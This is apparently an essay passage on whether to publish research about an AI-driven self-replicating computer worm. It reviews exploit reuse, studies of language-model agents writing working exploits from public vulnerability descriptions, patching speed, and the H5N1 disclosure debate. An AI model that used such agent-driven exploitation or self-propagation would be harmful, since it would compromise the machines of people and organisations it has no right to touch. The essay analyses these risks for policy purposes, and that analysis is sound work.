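In some cases, attackers almost certainly reused published code. In August 2002, David Litchfield demonstrated an exploit for a flaw in Microsoft's database software at a security conference. Whoever wrote the Slammer worm, which spread the following January, used his code as a template. The worm infected about 75,000 machines, most of them within ten minutes, although Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier.

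Slammer might have been written even without Litchfield's published code, which it reused. Its author could have worked from the patch, and the worm was tiny, so the code may have saved days rather than months. But without it, the author might have lost interest before finishing. Reuse probably saved more work with WannaCry, which used an exploit that a group called the Shadow Brokers had stolen from the US National Security Agency and leaked only four weeks earlier.

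The closest parallel to releasing the Toronto worm's code is the release of Mirai, a program that took over cameras and home routers by trying factory passwords. No vendor could fix those passwords on millions of devices with one patch. Mirai's author posted the complete source code at the end of September 2016. The telecoms company Level 3 had counted about 213,000 infected devices before the release, and by mid-October it counted 493,000. Some of that growth might have happened without the release, but other criminals soon produced their own versions from the code.

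Criminals also use tools that security professionals publish for legitimate testing. In 2020, Paul Litvak of the security company Intezer compared 129 of these tools with malware samples and reports of attacks, and found that criminals and state-backed groups used many of them. These groups preferred tools that were easy to add to their own programs and were less interested in those that required more expertise. Litvak suggested that developers put unusual values in their code so that defenders could recognise copies.

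His results fit the idea of a Goldilocks zone, because ease of use affected which tools spread. They also suggest that a rough research program is less dangerous than a polished one with a manual. But a criminal can now ask a coding model to polish the program and write the manual.

### When an agent can write the exploit

Much of the older evidence comes from a time when turning a public description of a flaw into a working exploit took skill and patience. In a 2024 experiment by Fang and colleagues, GPT-4's success rate fell from 87% to 7% when the team withheld these descriptions. The agent could do the skilled work, but it usually needed the description to know where to start.

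*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah et al., 2025) tested this on a larger scale. Its AI agents read the public information about each flaw, rebuilt the vulnerable software and tried to write a working exploit. They succeeded with 428 of 841 recent flaws (51%), at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. Withholding the exploit for one of those 428 flaws may cost a well-equipped attacker only a few dollars. Withholding still matters for the other 413, at least until models improve.

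Guan and colleagues report that their worm can start exploiting flaws within hours of their publication. It succeeded on flaws from April and May 2026 with the help of public documents, which supports the claim for at least some flaws on undefended machines. A company's server is a harder target than a laboratory copy of a program because it may have unusual settings or an active defence.

Leaving technical details out of a security advisory hinders attackers only a little, because the patch itself shows what changed. Rescorla mentioned rumours that criminals studied patches to find the flaws those patches fixed. That used to take a specialist, but an AI agent can now do some of the work.

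A simple calculation shows why patching speed becomes more important. Suppose organisations patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every 30 days. If attackers need 20 days to write an exploit, 63% of the machines are still vulnerable when the attacks begin. If an agent lets them write it in one day, 98% are. Publishing the exploit would save them only that day and raise the figure to 100%. If organisations instead patch half of the remaining machines every three days, 20% are still vulnerable a week after the patch comes out, compared with 85% at the slower pace.

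The numbers are invented, but they suggest that spending money on faster patching would often do more good than arguing over exploit code. Rescorla reached a similar conclusion in 2004 and recommended automatic updates to reduce the harm from disclosure.

Patching quickly is also risky. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, including some in hospitals and airports. Testing each update first would avoid many such failures but leave machines exposed for longer. Organisations also have to wait for patches that overloaded maintainers haven't written yet.

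Even perfect patching wouldn't have stopped the Toronto worm, because it could also use weak passwords and careless settings. An advisory also doesn't explain how to build the worm's harness, so withholding it still forces an attacker to do some work, though a coding model could help.

### Reactions to the Toronto paper

The New York Times first reported the Toronto paper, and later coverage mostly treated it as a warning. In Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns*, David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who wasn't directly involved, called it a "wake-up call" and wanted researchers to develop countermeasures as soon as possible. He also called the technology "dual use", because AI that finds weaknesses for a worm can also find them for a defender.

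Lie knows the field, but he works at the same university as several of the authors, so his approval is weaker support than an outsider's would be. He also talked mainly about the threat. He didn't accuse the team of hype or recklessness, but he said little about either charge.

The team's website would give some basis for a charge of hype. It warns that the world is unprepared for the threat and that every machine connected to the internet is now a potential target, and it says the worm reduces an attacker's marginal cost to zero because it runs on stolen computing power. The experiment doesn't support such broad claims, because the worm spread through a flat, undefended network and its model ran on the researchers' own GPUs.

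The same website also includes the more careful explanation that the worm spreads more slowly than older ones because each target requires hundreds of requests to the model, and that this gives defenders more time. A reader who sees only the headlines would probably miss this.

Publishing the Toronto paper is harder to call reckless than building the worm. The team took official advice and withheld the parts that would save an attacker the most work. The finding gave attackers a hint, but they could have got a similar one from the self-replication experiment by Air and colleagues. Keeping the paper secret would therefore have hidden less from attackers than its novelty suggests.

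### How far the comparison with biology holds

Biologists faced a similar decision in 2011. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. A US advisory board recommended that the journals publish the findings without the details needed to repeat the work. Supporters of full publication argued that the details would help health agencies recognise dangerous mutations in wild birds.

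In March 2012, the board reversed its advice after seeing revised papers and new information. Its members unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's. Officials had also struggled to find a lawful, practical way to give the details only to people who needed them. Both papers were published in full that year.

Like a new virus, the AI-driven worm has no quick fix. A vaccine takes months to develop and longer to manufacture and distribute, and a company may need years to rebuild its network. In both cases, publication can help an attacker long before it protects most of the possible victims. Of the similarities between the two, this delay best supports restraint in publishing, and Shevlane and Dafoe's framework explains why it matters more than whether the research belongs to biology or computing.

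The comparison does not hold in other respects. Working attack code is easier to use than a biological protocol, which is a reason to restrict the code more tightly. But the possible harm is smaller, which is a reason to restrict it less. A pandemic virus can kill millions of people, and nobody can switch it off. An owner can disconnect an infected computer and restore it from a backup, and the worm stops spreading if defenders cut it off from every machine that can run its model.

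Secrecy is also likely to last longer in biology, because few laboratories can do the flu experiments and most depend on funders and regulators who can ask them to stop. In AI, anyone with a suitable GPU can experiment with an open-weight model at home, and each new release may make this easier.

Restricting worm research is therefore more likely to gain months than decades. A few months could be enough for a government to warn hospitals, or for a security company to test its detectors against the worm at the university. That time would do little to help a hospital that first hears about the threat when the paper comes out.
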